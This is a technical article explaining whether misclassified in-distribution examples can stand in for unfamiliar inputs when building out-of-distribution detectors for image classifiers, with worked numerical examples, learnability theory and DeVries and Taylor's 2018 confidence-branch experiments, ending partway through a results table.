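# Misclassified training examples as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs in novelty detection

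## Errors, unfamiliar inputs and the missing training data

Novelty detection in machine learning is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. When the model is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, researchers usually call the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data. An OOD input comes from a different source, usually one whose classes the classifier never learned. The builder of a detector therefore lacks examples of the inputs it must reject, and needs a proxy, some other data to use in their place. One readily available proxy is the set of ID examples that the classifier gets wrong. These errors resemble unfamiliar inputs in that the classifier's answer is untrustworthy in both cases. But a misclassified photograph of a cat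 still belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, so it is unclear how much a detector can learn from it about things that are not animals.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes several fields that developed separately while working on much the same problem. Strictly, "novelty detection" assumes a single normal class, and the multi-class version is called "open-set recognition" or "OOD detection", but many papers use the names interchangeably.

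### How a classifier can be confident about a lorry

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. Its earlier layers turn a photograph x into a list of numbers, the features φ(x). A last linear layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits. In the notation of Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, the logits are z = Wφ(x) + b, where W and b are weights fixed by training. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

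p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The class probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability commonly serves as its confidence.

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Now suppose a photograph of a lorry produces −1, −4 and −5. The probabilities are the same, even though the lower logits might suggest that the lorry resembles none of the animals. Every logit has dropped by 5, and the common factor exp(−5) cancels in the division. The calculation has no option for "none of these", so the 93.6% means only that the picture is probably of a cat if it shows a cat, a dog or a horse.

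The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, summed over the training examples. If those examples include no lorries, a confident answer on a lorry adds nothing to the loss, so training does not correct it, and the logits for lorries are whatever the weights happen to produce. Softmax makes the problem worse because it exponentiates the logits, so a gap of 3 between two of them means odds of about 20 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that small additions to the logits can therefore change the probabilities a great deal, and that a softmax seldom spreads its probability evenly over the classes. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

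### Three photographs and three tasks

Suppose the animal classifier receives three photographs: a sharp one of a cat, which it labels "cat"; a blurred one of a cat, which it labels "dog"; and one of a lorry, which it labels "cat". Its training set included blurred photographs, so the blurred cat counts as ID. The task determines which of the three a detector should reject.

| Photograph and the network's label | OOD detection | Misclassification detection | Failure detection |
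|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat, "cat" | accept | accept | accept |
| Blurred cat, "dog" | accept | reject | reject |
| Lorry, "cat" | reject | not part of the test | reject |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separates OOD inputs from all in-distribution (ID) inputs, including those the network misclassifies. Misclassification detection separates the ID inputs that the network gets wrong from those it gets right. Failure detection rejects both OOD inputs and misclassified ID inputs.

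The second row is the difficult case. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish an "outlier label", which records where an input came from, from a "failure label", which records whether the classifier got it wrong. Most papers on OOD detection give catching a classifier's failures as their goal, but test their detectors against the outlier label. Under that test, a detector is penalised for rejecting the blurred cat, even though a user would want it rejected. This criticism matters a good deal for detectors built from errors, because they learn to reject inputs like the blurred cat.

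The definition of "in-distribution" can also vary. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish covariate shift, in which familiar classes look different (a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training pictures showed dogs on grass), from semantic shift, in which a new class appears (a fox given to a classifier of dogs and cats). They count both as OOD. If the training photographs had all been sharp, the blurred cat would be both an error and a case of covariate shift. Jaeger and colleagues consider it highly subjective where outliers begin when appearance changes. Benchmarks mostly use semantic shift. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, follow the standard practice of treating a dataset as OOD if its classes do not overlap with those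 of the training set.

Papers also use different names for the tasks. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses "failure prediction" for misclassification detection, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) uses "failure detection" for the same narrow task.

### Scores, thresholds and how to count

A detector computes a score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. It accepts the input if s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. The highest softmax probability is one possible score.

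Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors, because if one photograph in a hundred shows a lorry, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose four animal photographs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three lorries score 0.92, 0.55 and 0.40. The animal scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one animal and one lorry. In the other two, the lorry at 0.92 scores higher than the animals at 0.90 and 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or about 83%, whereas random scores would give 50%. The AUROC for misclassification detection is calculated the same way, with correctly classified ID inputs in place of the animals and errors in place of the lorries.

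FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures a detector at one particular threshold. A detector needs a threshold in use, but the AUROC is calculated without choosing one. Suppose a threshold is set so that the detector accepts nineteen of twenty animal photographs (ID). If it also accepts four of ten lorry photographs (OOD), FPR@95 is 40%. A lower value is better. ID inputs are the positive class here, as in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018). In a paper that treats OOD inputs as positive, FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change FPR@95 considerably.

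### One score for two problems

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as related problems, and tested the highest softmax probability as a score for both. Without changing the trained classifiers, they recorded this probability for each test input and measured how well it separated correct predictions from wrong ones, and ID inputs from those in other datasets.

The AUROC for detecting errors was 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The AUROC for detecting OOD inputs was 95% when the CIFAR-10 classifier also received photographs of scenes, and 85% when a classifier of handwritten digits received letters in printed typefaces. The digit classifier's confidence averaged 92% on the letters, so it was misleading as a probability of being right. It was still useful for detection because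 it was usually higher on real digits, and a detector relies only on that difference.

These results come from networks of 2016, but the score is still used. Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from several fields in 2022 and found it the best overall, and Shin and Kim still call it the canonical baseline for predicting errors in 2026. It is also still weak on OOD inputs. For a small network trained on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.8% when the OOD images came from similar datasets and 79.3% when they came from very different ones. For DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model that they fine-tuned on the thousand classes of ImageNet, the AUROC was 81.7% on similar datasets and 90.6% on very different ones. Because the datasets differ, these figures do not measure progress from one network to the other or since 2016. Even with the large model, the score puts nearly one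 in five pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order when the unfamiliar images come from similar datasets.

The first reason to think that errors might stand in for OOD inputs is that a single score drops on both. This is not a strong reason, because two groups can share a low score and have little else in common. Shin and Kim hold that detecting a confident error is "structurally distinct" from flagging an anomalous input. They note that detectors designed for OOD inputs consistently do worse than the softmax baseline at detecting errors, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* cites several studies with similar findings. But this evidence is about using OOD detectors on errors, so it does not settle whether a detector built from errors will work on OOD inputs, which is what a proxy would need to do.

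### Why a detector needs a proxy, and what errors can supply

The animal classifier's owner could add lorries to the training set, but it would still lack bicycles, X-rays, handwriting, noise and every other kind of unfamiliar input. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) observe in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that there can be infinitely many out-of-distribution examples, which makes retraining on them intractable.

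A builder can use ID data alone to set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Without OOD examples, though, the builder can't tell how many OOD inputs the detector accepts at that threshold, or whether a slightly higher one would stop most of them while rejecting few additional ID inputs. Any choice that weighs the two kinds of mistake against each other requires examples of both kinds of input. Researchers often use real OOD data for tuning. Li and colleagues, for instance, selected the settings of the detectors they compared using both ID and OOD validation samples. Someone deploying a classifier may have no OOD samples.

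Misclassified training examples can stand in for the missing unfamiliar inputs at different stages of building a detector, and the stage matters when judging the evidence.

The most modest use of errors is to set the threshold, without changing the network or its score. DeVries and Taylor found the threshold that best separated misclassified images from correctly classified ones in a held-out set, then applied it to OOD inputs. They call the errors a "conservative proxy" because this threshold was always higher than the best one for OOD inputs, and so rejected more inputs.

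Errors can also shape the score itself, without anybody marking them as errors. LeVine and colleagues add to the classifier a learned temperature, a number which the network computes for each input and by which it divides its logits. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Under the ordinary cross-entropy loss this lowers the penalty for a wrong answer and raises it for a right one, so training pushes the temperature up where the network tends to be wrong. The builder supplies neither OOD data nor labels for errors, and hopes that unfamiliar inputs will later receive the same treatment. (The confidence branch that DeVries and Taylor train relies on errors in a comparable way, with an added term in the loss.)

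The most direct way to use the errors is to train a second network with them as negatives and correct classifications as positives. That network learns to predict whether the classifier is right, often from the classifier's internal features. ConfidNet, one of the detectors that Jaeger and colleagues tested, is similar, but it extends the classifier and learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class, which is a graded target instead of a right-or-wrong label. A recent example, *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), uses the activations of several layers and adds rotated, shifted and noisy images to produce more failures.

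It also matters whether the errors come from training or held-out data. DeVries and Taylor found that large networks can learn to classify every example in a small training set correctly, which leaves no training errors to learn from. Held-out examples still produce errors, but setting them aside leaves less labelled data for training, and an accurate classifier misclassifies few of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network, with its 5% error rate, would misclassify about 500 of 10,000 held-out images.

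Errors are one of several possible proxies for unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a separate collection of real, unrelated inputs as well as its own data. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the method as adding a loss term that pushes the classifier's probabilities on those inputs towards uniform. Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) used synthetic outliers, training a generator to produce examples at the edge of the training data and a classifier to give them uniform probabilities. Altered training images are the easiest of the three to make. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried them in the same paper as the softmax baseline, training an additional detector with blurred, rotated and noisy digits as its abnormal class.

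## What a detector trained on errors estimates: the mathematical analysis

A detector trained to separate misclassified examples from correctly classified ones learns how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each input. The ideal OOD detector instead estimates how much more common an input is among OOD data than among ID data. The two quantities can rise together, but their definitions do not require it.

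### The two ratios

Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of ID and OOD inputs at x, which describe how often inputs like x turn up in each kind of data. Let r(x) be the error rate at x, the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh ID input there, and let e be its error rate over all ID inputs. Misclassified ID inputs then have density p_in(x)·r(x)/e, and correctly classified ones have density p_in(x)·(1 − r(x))/(1 − e).

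Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, start from the best possible detector of errors, which rejects x when the density of errors there exceeds the density of correct inputs by a chosen factor. The ratio of the two densities is

p(x | error) / p(x | correct) = [r(x) / (1 − r(x))] · [(1 − e) / e]

The density p_in(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. The ratio then depends on x only through the error rate r(x) and rises with it, so the best error detector ranks inputs by error rate, regardless of how rare they are.

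In OOD detection the two groups are OOD inputs and ID inputs, and nothing cancels:

g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) note in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that this density ratio is the optimal score for telling OOD inputs from ID inputs. This follows from the classical Neyman–Pearson problem of finding the best test between two known distributions.

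A detector uses only the order in which its score places the inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR@95. The error rate therefore ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does when g(x) = h(r(x)) for some increasing function h, or equivalently when

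p_out(x) = h(r(x)) · p_in(x)

The OOD data would have to look like the ID data with extra weight on the inputs where the classifier often fails. Anyone who uses errors as a proxy for OOD data assumes that something close to this holds. They cannot check the assumption from the errors, because the errors contain no OOD inputs.

### When the strangest input looks safest

Take a classifier whose input is a single number x and whose two classes are equally common. Inputs from one class follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, and inputs from the other follow a normal distribution with mean +2 and variance 1. The best classifier goes by the sign of x. It is wrong on 2.3% of inputs, and its error rate at x is

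r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(4|x|))

For the OOD data, suppose that values spread evenly between −10 and 10, which gives them a density of 0.05 throughout.

| x | Error rate r(x) | ID density p_in(x) | OOD-to-ID ratio g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.027 | 1.9 |
| 8 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 16 million |

An input of 8 is six standard deviations from the nearer class mean, so it almost never occurs in the ID data. It is by far the most suspicious of the four inputs by the density ratio, but the safest by the error rate. The error rate is highest at 0, which is over ten million times more common in the ID data than 8.

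Over the whole range, the error score has an AUROC of about 20%, far below chance, while the density ratio reaches roughly 85%. Better training would not improve the error score's result, because the calculation already uses the true error rate. Reversing the score's ranking would raise its AUROC to about 80%, but someone building a detector without OOD examples could not know to reverse it.

### When errors give the right ranking

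In another example, a different classifier's inputs are divided into two regions. Region A contains 90% of the ID inputs, and the classifier gets 2% of these wrong. Region B contains the other 10%, and the classifier gets 30% of these wrong. Of the OOD inputs, 20% fall in A and 80% in B.

The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. Region A contributes 1.8 of the 4.8 percentage points, so 37.5% of the errors lie in A and 62.5% in B. Of the correctly classified inputs, 92.6% lie in A and 7.4% in B.

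| Region | Error rate | Error-to-correct ratio | OOD-to-ID ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.375 / 0.926 ≈ 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22 |
| B | 30% | 0.625 / 0.074 ≈ 8.5 | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 |

Both ratios mark B as the suspicious region, so a detector trained on the errors ranks the inputs just as the ideal OOD detector would. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 85%, the highest that any detector can reach if it only observes which region an input falls in. Rejecting everything in B would stop 80% of the OOD inputs at the cost of 10% of the ID inputs. (The closeness of 8.5 and 8 is a coincidence and makes no difference to the ranking.)

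The detector's success depends on where the OOD inputs fall. It ranks the two regions correctly whenever more than 10% of the OOD inputs fall in B, since B holds 10% of the ID data. If only 5% fell in B, the same detector's AUROC would drop to 47.5%, slightly worse than chance, even though the classifier and its errors were unchanged.

### Overlapping classes and sparse data

Whether errors are concentrated where OOD inputs fall depends partly on what causes the errors. Some occur because the classes overlap. A badly blurred photograph could equally show a cat or a dog, and more training photographs would not settle which. Others occur because the training set has too few examples of some kind of input. If it contains only a handful of cats photographed from below, the network may mislabel the next one, even though a person would recognise it.

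Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, give the usual names for the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is present in the data themselves, and more training data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. The error rate splits in the same way. Writing r*(x) for the error rate of the best possible classifier,

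r(x) = r*(x) + [r(x) − r*(x)]

Overlap between classes determines r*(x), and the bracket is the excess due to this particular classifier.

In the example with two normal distributions, the excess is zero because the classifier is the best possible, so every error comes from overlap between the distributions. The errors cluster around x = 0, where the ID density is still about a quarter of its peak. They mark the boundary between two familiar classes and give no information about unfamiliarity.

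Errors caused by sparse data do carry some information about unfamiliarity, because a high excess tends to go with a low p_in(x). If region B in the second example consists of unusual views of familiar animals, unfamiliar objects would plausibly end up there too. But a network too simple for its task also makes excess errors on common inputs, and rare inputs can be easy, as the input of 8 was.

A detector trained on labels of right and wrong learns the sum of the two parts, because the labels don't record why the classifier failed. The mixture should also change as the classifier improves. More training data removes the errors due to sparsity and leaves those due to overlap, so the errors of a better classifier may well be fewer, as Granese and colleagues also warn, and less useful as a proxy for unfamiliar inputs.

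Even if errors tracked sparsity perfectly, they would reveal only p_in(x), one of the two densities in the density ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking inputs by p_in(x) alone is equivalent to optimally distinguishing ID inputs from uniform noise. They offer this as a reason why density estimates work poorly as OOD scores for images, since a detector that can tell cats from random pixels can't necessarily tell cats from lorries.

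### Where there are no training data

The error rate r(x) is the proportion of ID inputs at x that are misclassified, so it is undefined where there are no ID inputs. The ideal OOD detector always rejects inputs there, because Franc and colleagues define the density ratio as infinite wherever p_in(x) = 0. A detector trained on errors still outputs a number there, but no term in its training loss depends on that number.

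Far from the training data, a detector's output depends on how the detector is built. In the example with two normal distributions, a detector that models the log-odds of an error as a linear function of |x| can fit the true error rate exactly, with log-odds of −4|x|. At x = 100, where it has no training data, it puts the probability of an error at about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and accepts the input.

A different detector adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. With enough bumps, it can match the same error rate arbitrarily closely over the range of the data. At x = 100, every bump is effectively zero, so the log-odds are 0 and the estimated error probability is 50%, which leads to rejection at most thresholds. The two detectors learned from the same errors and agree wherever those errors occurred, so their disagreement at x = 100 comes entirely from their architectures.

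Many neural networks consist of linear layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs) between them, which replace negative values with zero, so their output is piecewise linear. If a detector is such a network, its log-odds eventually change at a constant rate along a straight line leading away from the data. Unless that rate is zero, the estimated probability of an error approaches 0 or 1 as the distance grows. The errors near the data do little to determine which of these values it approaches.

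Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training OOD detectors on outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space, so that the quantity the detector estimates is defined everywhere. Misclassified training examples are ID inputs by definition, so they cannot provide that coverage.

Most error detectors do not read x itself, however. They read the classifier's features or its class probabilities, and a lorry can land among ID examples there even though its pixels resemble nothing in the training set. The score that Dadalto and colleagues train on errors is a case in point. It has the form

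s(x) = Σ_y Σ_y′ d(y, y′) · p_y(x) · p_y′(x)

where p_y(x) is the softmax probability of class y, and the weights d(y, y′) are learned. A pair of classes receives a large weight if the classifier tends to split its probability between them when it is wrong and not when it is right. But the cat and the lorry to which the animal classifier gave identical softmax probabilities receive identical scores whatever the weights. The lorry then needs no extrapolation, and the detector treats it as an ordinary cat. How often trained networks place OOD inputs among their errors, and how often among their correct answers, is something that only measurement can settle.

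### What learning from familiar data can guarantee

Using errors as a proxy involves an assumption about the OOD data, which raises the question of whether a method could do without one. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when OOD detection is learnable under probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of what an algorithm can learn from a finite sample. OOD detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, trained on ID data alone, approaches the best achievable performance as its sample grows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers both the average loss at a threshold and the AUROC.

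No algorithm can do this if every pair is allowed, because some pairs overlap. Suppose a blurred photograph could equally well show a dog or a fox, and the classifier was never trained on foxes. The best decision is to accept the photograph if foxes are rare in use and to reject it if they are common. The training data contain no foxes in either case, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which is wrong in one of them.

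Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that members of the family can label in every possible way. It measures the family's flexibility, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite value normally guarantees success. For fully connected networks, OOD detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that one should not expect to find an algorithm that works in every case.

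They also show that if the ID data come from one of a finite number of distributions, low average loss is learnable exactly when a single detector can be close to optimal for both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for milder conditions. They distinguish uniform learning, where one can say beforehand how many examples will suffice, from non-uniform learning, where that number may depend on the unknown distribution. Their results for the main assumptions are as follows.

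| Assumption about ID and OOD inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | impossible | impossible |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | possible | possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | possible | possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the ID region is convex | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
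| As in the previous row, and the ID data have a density | possible | impossible in two or more dimensions |

The impossibility in the first row is stronger than the 2022 result because it holds for non-uniform learning and places no limit on the family of detectors. If a fraction α of the inputs in use are OOD, then for any algorithm there are distributions on which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α), which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect detector. In the counterexample, each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, and the missing number cannot be identified from a finite sample of accepted numbers.

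When a gap separates the two kinds of input, a simple algorithm succeeds. It draws a ball around every training example, with a radius equal to the known width of the gap, and accepts any input inside a ball. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real datasets and benchmarks have similar helpful properties.

Their algorithms use the positions of the ID examples and ignore the class labels, so the guarantees don't depend on whether a classifier got an example right. Errors could still be useful under a different assumption. But the assumption under which errors rank inputs perfectly, p_out(x) = h(r(x))·p_in(x), puts OOD inputs only where ID inputs also occur. In this overlapping case, no detector can separate the two completely, which is why the best detector in the example with two regions reached an AUROC of only 85%.

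### What outlier data add

A builder who has outliers to train on can estimate the missing quantity directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what several such detectors would compute if training reached its ideal minimum. Here q(x) is the probability that x is ID, given that it came from a mixture of the ID data and the training outliers. This probability falls as g(x) rises, so it ranks inputs as the density ratio does. The highest class probability, given that x is ID, is m(x). For the best possible classifier, m(x) equals 1 − r(x), so errors enter the analysis through m(x).

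A network trained simply to tell ID data from outliers computes q(x). So, in effect, does energy-based detection, a method that trains a score computed from all the logits to differ between ID inputs and outliers. Another method adds an extra "background" class for the outliers. Its score is q(x) if the detector uses the probability of the background class, but q(x)·m(x) if it uses the highest probability among the ordinary classes. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on outliers, leads to

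s(x) = q(x) · [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K

where K is the number of classes.

The choice can change the ranking. Suppose the blurred cat has q = 0.9 and m = 0.5, and the lorry, which does not much resemble the training outliers, has q = 0.5 and m = 0.936. The cat is more familiar than the lorry by q(x) alone. Multiplying by m(x) gives 0.45 for the cat and 0.47 for the lorry, and outlier exposure with three classes gives 0.48 and 0.63. In both cases, the cat's ambiguity lowers its score enough to rank it below the lorry.

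If the OOD inputs encountered in use resemble the training outliers, q(x) is the optimal score and the factor m(x) only distorts it. If they do not, Bitterwolf and colleagues see m(x) as an advantage because it makes the score less dependent on the choice of outliers. In their experiments, the methods performed similarly when trained identically. Information about errors can therefore be useful in an OOD score, but each of these detectors combines it with an estimate that required outliers.

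### The best rule for rejecting both

A user who wants protection from every untrustworthy answer needs failure detection, and here the error rate belongs in the score by right. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the optimal rule. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting an ID input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD input, with 1 − c_in − c_out as the cost of accepting an ID input that the classifier gets wrong. For the best possible classifier, the rule is to reject x when

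(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in

and always to reject it when p_in(x) = 0. Setting c_out to zero leaves a threshold on the error rate, known as Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, errors cost nothing and only the density ratio remains. Franc and colleagues reached the same combination, r(x) + μ·g(x) with a constant μ, from three different starting points: minimising total cost, limiting the share of OOD inputs accepted, and requiring a minimum proportion of ID inputs among those accepted.

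The two normal distributions show why the rule needs both terms. With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.44 at x = 0, 0.03 at x = 2, 0.19 at x = 4 and about 1.6 million at x = 8. The rule rejects 0 because the classifier does no better than chance there, and it rejects 8 because an input there is almost certainly OOD. A threshold on the error rate alone could not reject both 0 and 8 while accepting 2 and 4. Nor could a threshold on the density ratio alone, because the ratio is higher at 4 than at 0.

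Narasimhan and colleagues also show that softmax confidence can fail badly as a substitute for the combined rule, even when all the OOD inputs belong to a single class missing from the training data. If a photograph has a 30% chance of showing a cat and a 70% chance of showing a lorry, an ideal classifier restricted to animals assigns "cat" 100% confidence, because a cat is the only animal the photograph could show. In another of their examples, every known class is equally likely for every input. With three animals, the highest probability is then always one third, whether the chance of a lorry is 1% or 99%. The error rate is always two thirds, so a detector trained on the errors would be equally uninformative.

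They propose estimating the two terms separately and combining them. The extra loss relative to the optimal rule is bounded by the average error in the estimated class probabilities plus the average error in the estimated density ratio. Misclassified examples can help estimate the class probabilities. For the density ratio, a builder without OOD data has to use an OOD score computed from ID data, such as one based on the size of the network's gradients or features, and the guarantee depends on how well that score approximates the ratio.

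## Learning confidence and setting a threshold from errors: the 2018 experiments

Only experiments can show how often real networks and images meet the conditions under which errors rank OOD inputs correctly. In 2018, DeVries and Taylor ran an early test that used errors both to train a confidence score and to set the detector's threshold.

### The confidence branch

DeVries and Taylor compare their method to an exam in which a student may ask for hints, each at a small cost in marks. A sensible student asks for hints only on the questions they are unsure of, so the hints show where the student's confidence was low. The network's version of this is a confidence branch, a small set of layers that reads the same features as the layer producing the logits, and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. During training, c determines how much of the correct answer the network receives. For each class,

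p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

where p is the softmax probability for that class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At c = 1 the network relies entirely on its own prediction, and at c = 0 it receives the answer outright. The loss for one example is

L = −log p′ − λ·log c

with p′ taken at the correct class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, calculated from the mixed probabilities. The second is the price of the hint, and λ sets how high that price is. Without it, the network could set c to 0 everywhere and have no loss at all. In use, the classifier gets no hints, and c becomes the detector's score.

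The best value of c for a single example follows from the loss. Let p now be the probability the network gives to the correct class. The mixed probability is then 1 − c(1 − p), and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c to zero gives

(1 − p) / (1 − c(1 − p)) = λ / c

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

If the formula gives a value above 1, the best c is 1. With λ = 0.25, c is 1 whenever p is at least 0.8. It falls to 0.4 at p = 0.5 and to 0.2 at p = 0. When p is below 0.8, the best c provides just enough of a hint to raise the mixed probability to 0.8.

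A misclassified example has p of at most 0.5, because some other class has a probability at least as high. Its best c at this λ is therefore 0.4 or less. But c also drops when the network assigns a fairly low probability to a correct answer. For example, an image of a cat correctly classified with a probability of 0.6 has a best c of 0.5. The branch therefore learns from a graded measure of error, without anyone having to label the examples as right or wrong.

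The branch can't choose c separately for every example, because it sees only the features and doesn't know the correct label. Examples with the same features must share one value. Suppose the network is almost certain of its answer on a group of such examples and is wrong on a fraction r of them. The average loss is then about −r·log(1 − c) − λ·log c, which is lowest at

c = λ / (λ + r)

In the earlier example, with error rates of 2% and 30% in the two regions, this gives confidences of 0.93 and 0.45 at λ = 0.25. The learned confidence falls as the error rate rises, so an ideally trained branch would rank the regions in the same order as the best error detector. It would also share that detector's weakness on OOD inputs in regions where the classifier rarely makes mistakes.

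### Budgets and hints

DeVries and Taylor found that in this simple version, c often drifted to 1 for every example as training went on, which made it useless as a score. They therefore introduced a budget β, a target for the average value of −log c. After each update of the weights, they raise λ if the average is above β, which increases the penalty for asking for hints, and lower λ if it is below.

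They used a budget of β = 0.3 in all the image experiments. If c were 1 on 90% of the examples, the other 10% would have to average −log c = 3 to use up that budget, or a c of about 0.05. Any budget between 0.1 and 1.0 gave similar results on OOD detection. They chose 0.3 because it put the best threshold near 0.5, which users would find easy to interpret.

Hints also interfered with learning to classify. The network sometimes relied on them for difficult examples instead of learning the more complicated boundary between the classes. This happens because a hint changes the derivative of the loss with respect to p from −1/p to −c / (1 − c(1 − p)). At λ = 0.25 and the c that minimizes the loss, the hint reduces the derivative to a quarter of its original size at p = 0.5 and to 1/36 at p = 0.1, so the examples on which the network does worst have the least influence on it.

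DeVries and Taylor responded by giving hints only half the time, for instance by applying the mixing formula to half of each batch, so that wrong answers on the other half have their full effect on the classifier. The resulting networks had test errors within about 0.2 percentage points of those without the branch.

### Keeping errors in the training set

A network that classifies its whole training set correctly may still do well on new images, but its confidence branch has no errors left to learn from. DeVries and Taylor observed that once the errors disappeared, the branch began to give low confidence to images that should have been easy, and its estimates quickly worsened.

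The budget probably contributes to this. Suppose the network gives every training image a probability of at least 0.99 for its correct class. By the formula above, the best c is 1 for all of them unless λ is below about 0.01. But the average of −log c is then zero, so the adjustment rule keeps lowering λ until using hints on some images reduces the loss. With no errors left, the low values of c go to images the network classifies correctly, and small, unimportant differences in p determine which ones.

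Their remedy was heavy data augmentation, which alters the training images at random each time they are fed to the network. They used standard cropping and flipping, and added Cutout, a technique from their earlier work that masks random regions of an image. A network that has memorised a photograph of a cat may still misclassify it when a block covers the cat's head. They suggest that early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example, may also help. They report no figures for training without Cutout, so how much it helped is unknown.

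Augmentation also changes which errors the branch learns from. Some of the masked images will lack the part needed to recognise the object, so even a perfect classifier would get them wrong. The branch learns more from such errors about missing information than about unfamiliar objects.

### How well the learned confidence detected OOD images

DeVries and Taylor first tried the branch on an artificial problem with two inputs, two classes and 500 training points. The classes occupied opposite corners of a square, with varying amounts of noise. Confidence was low in the noisy regions where the classes mixed and high in regions with only one class. An estimate of the error rate should behave this way, but the experiment barely tests novelty detection, since all the uncertain regions contained plenty of training data.

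For the main experiments, they trained three image classifiers (DenseNet, WideResNet and VGG13) on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The OOD images came from the test sets used in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. These were TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of mostly everyday objects and animals, and two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. TinyImageNet and LSUN each appeared twice, once cropped and once shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives the results for all these images pooled, averaged over five runs. The softmax baseline used separate networks without the branch.

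| Training data and network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, learned confidence | FPR@95, softmax | FPR@95, learned confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.1% | 95.3% | 40.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.9% | 95.7% | 36.1% | 23.3% |
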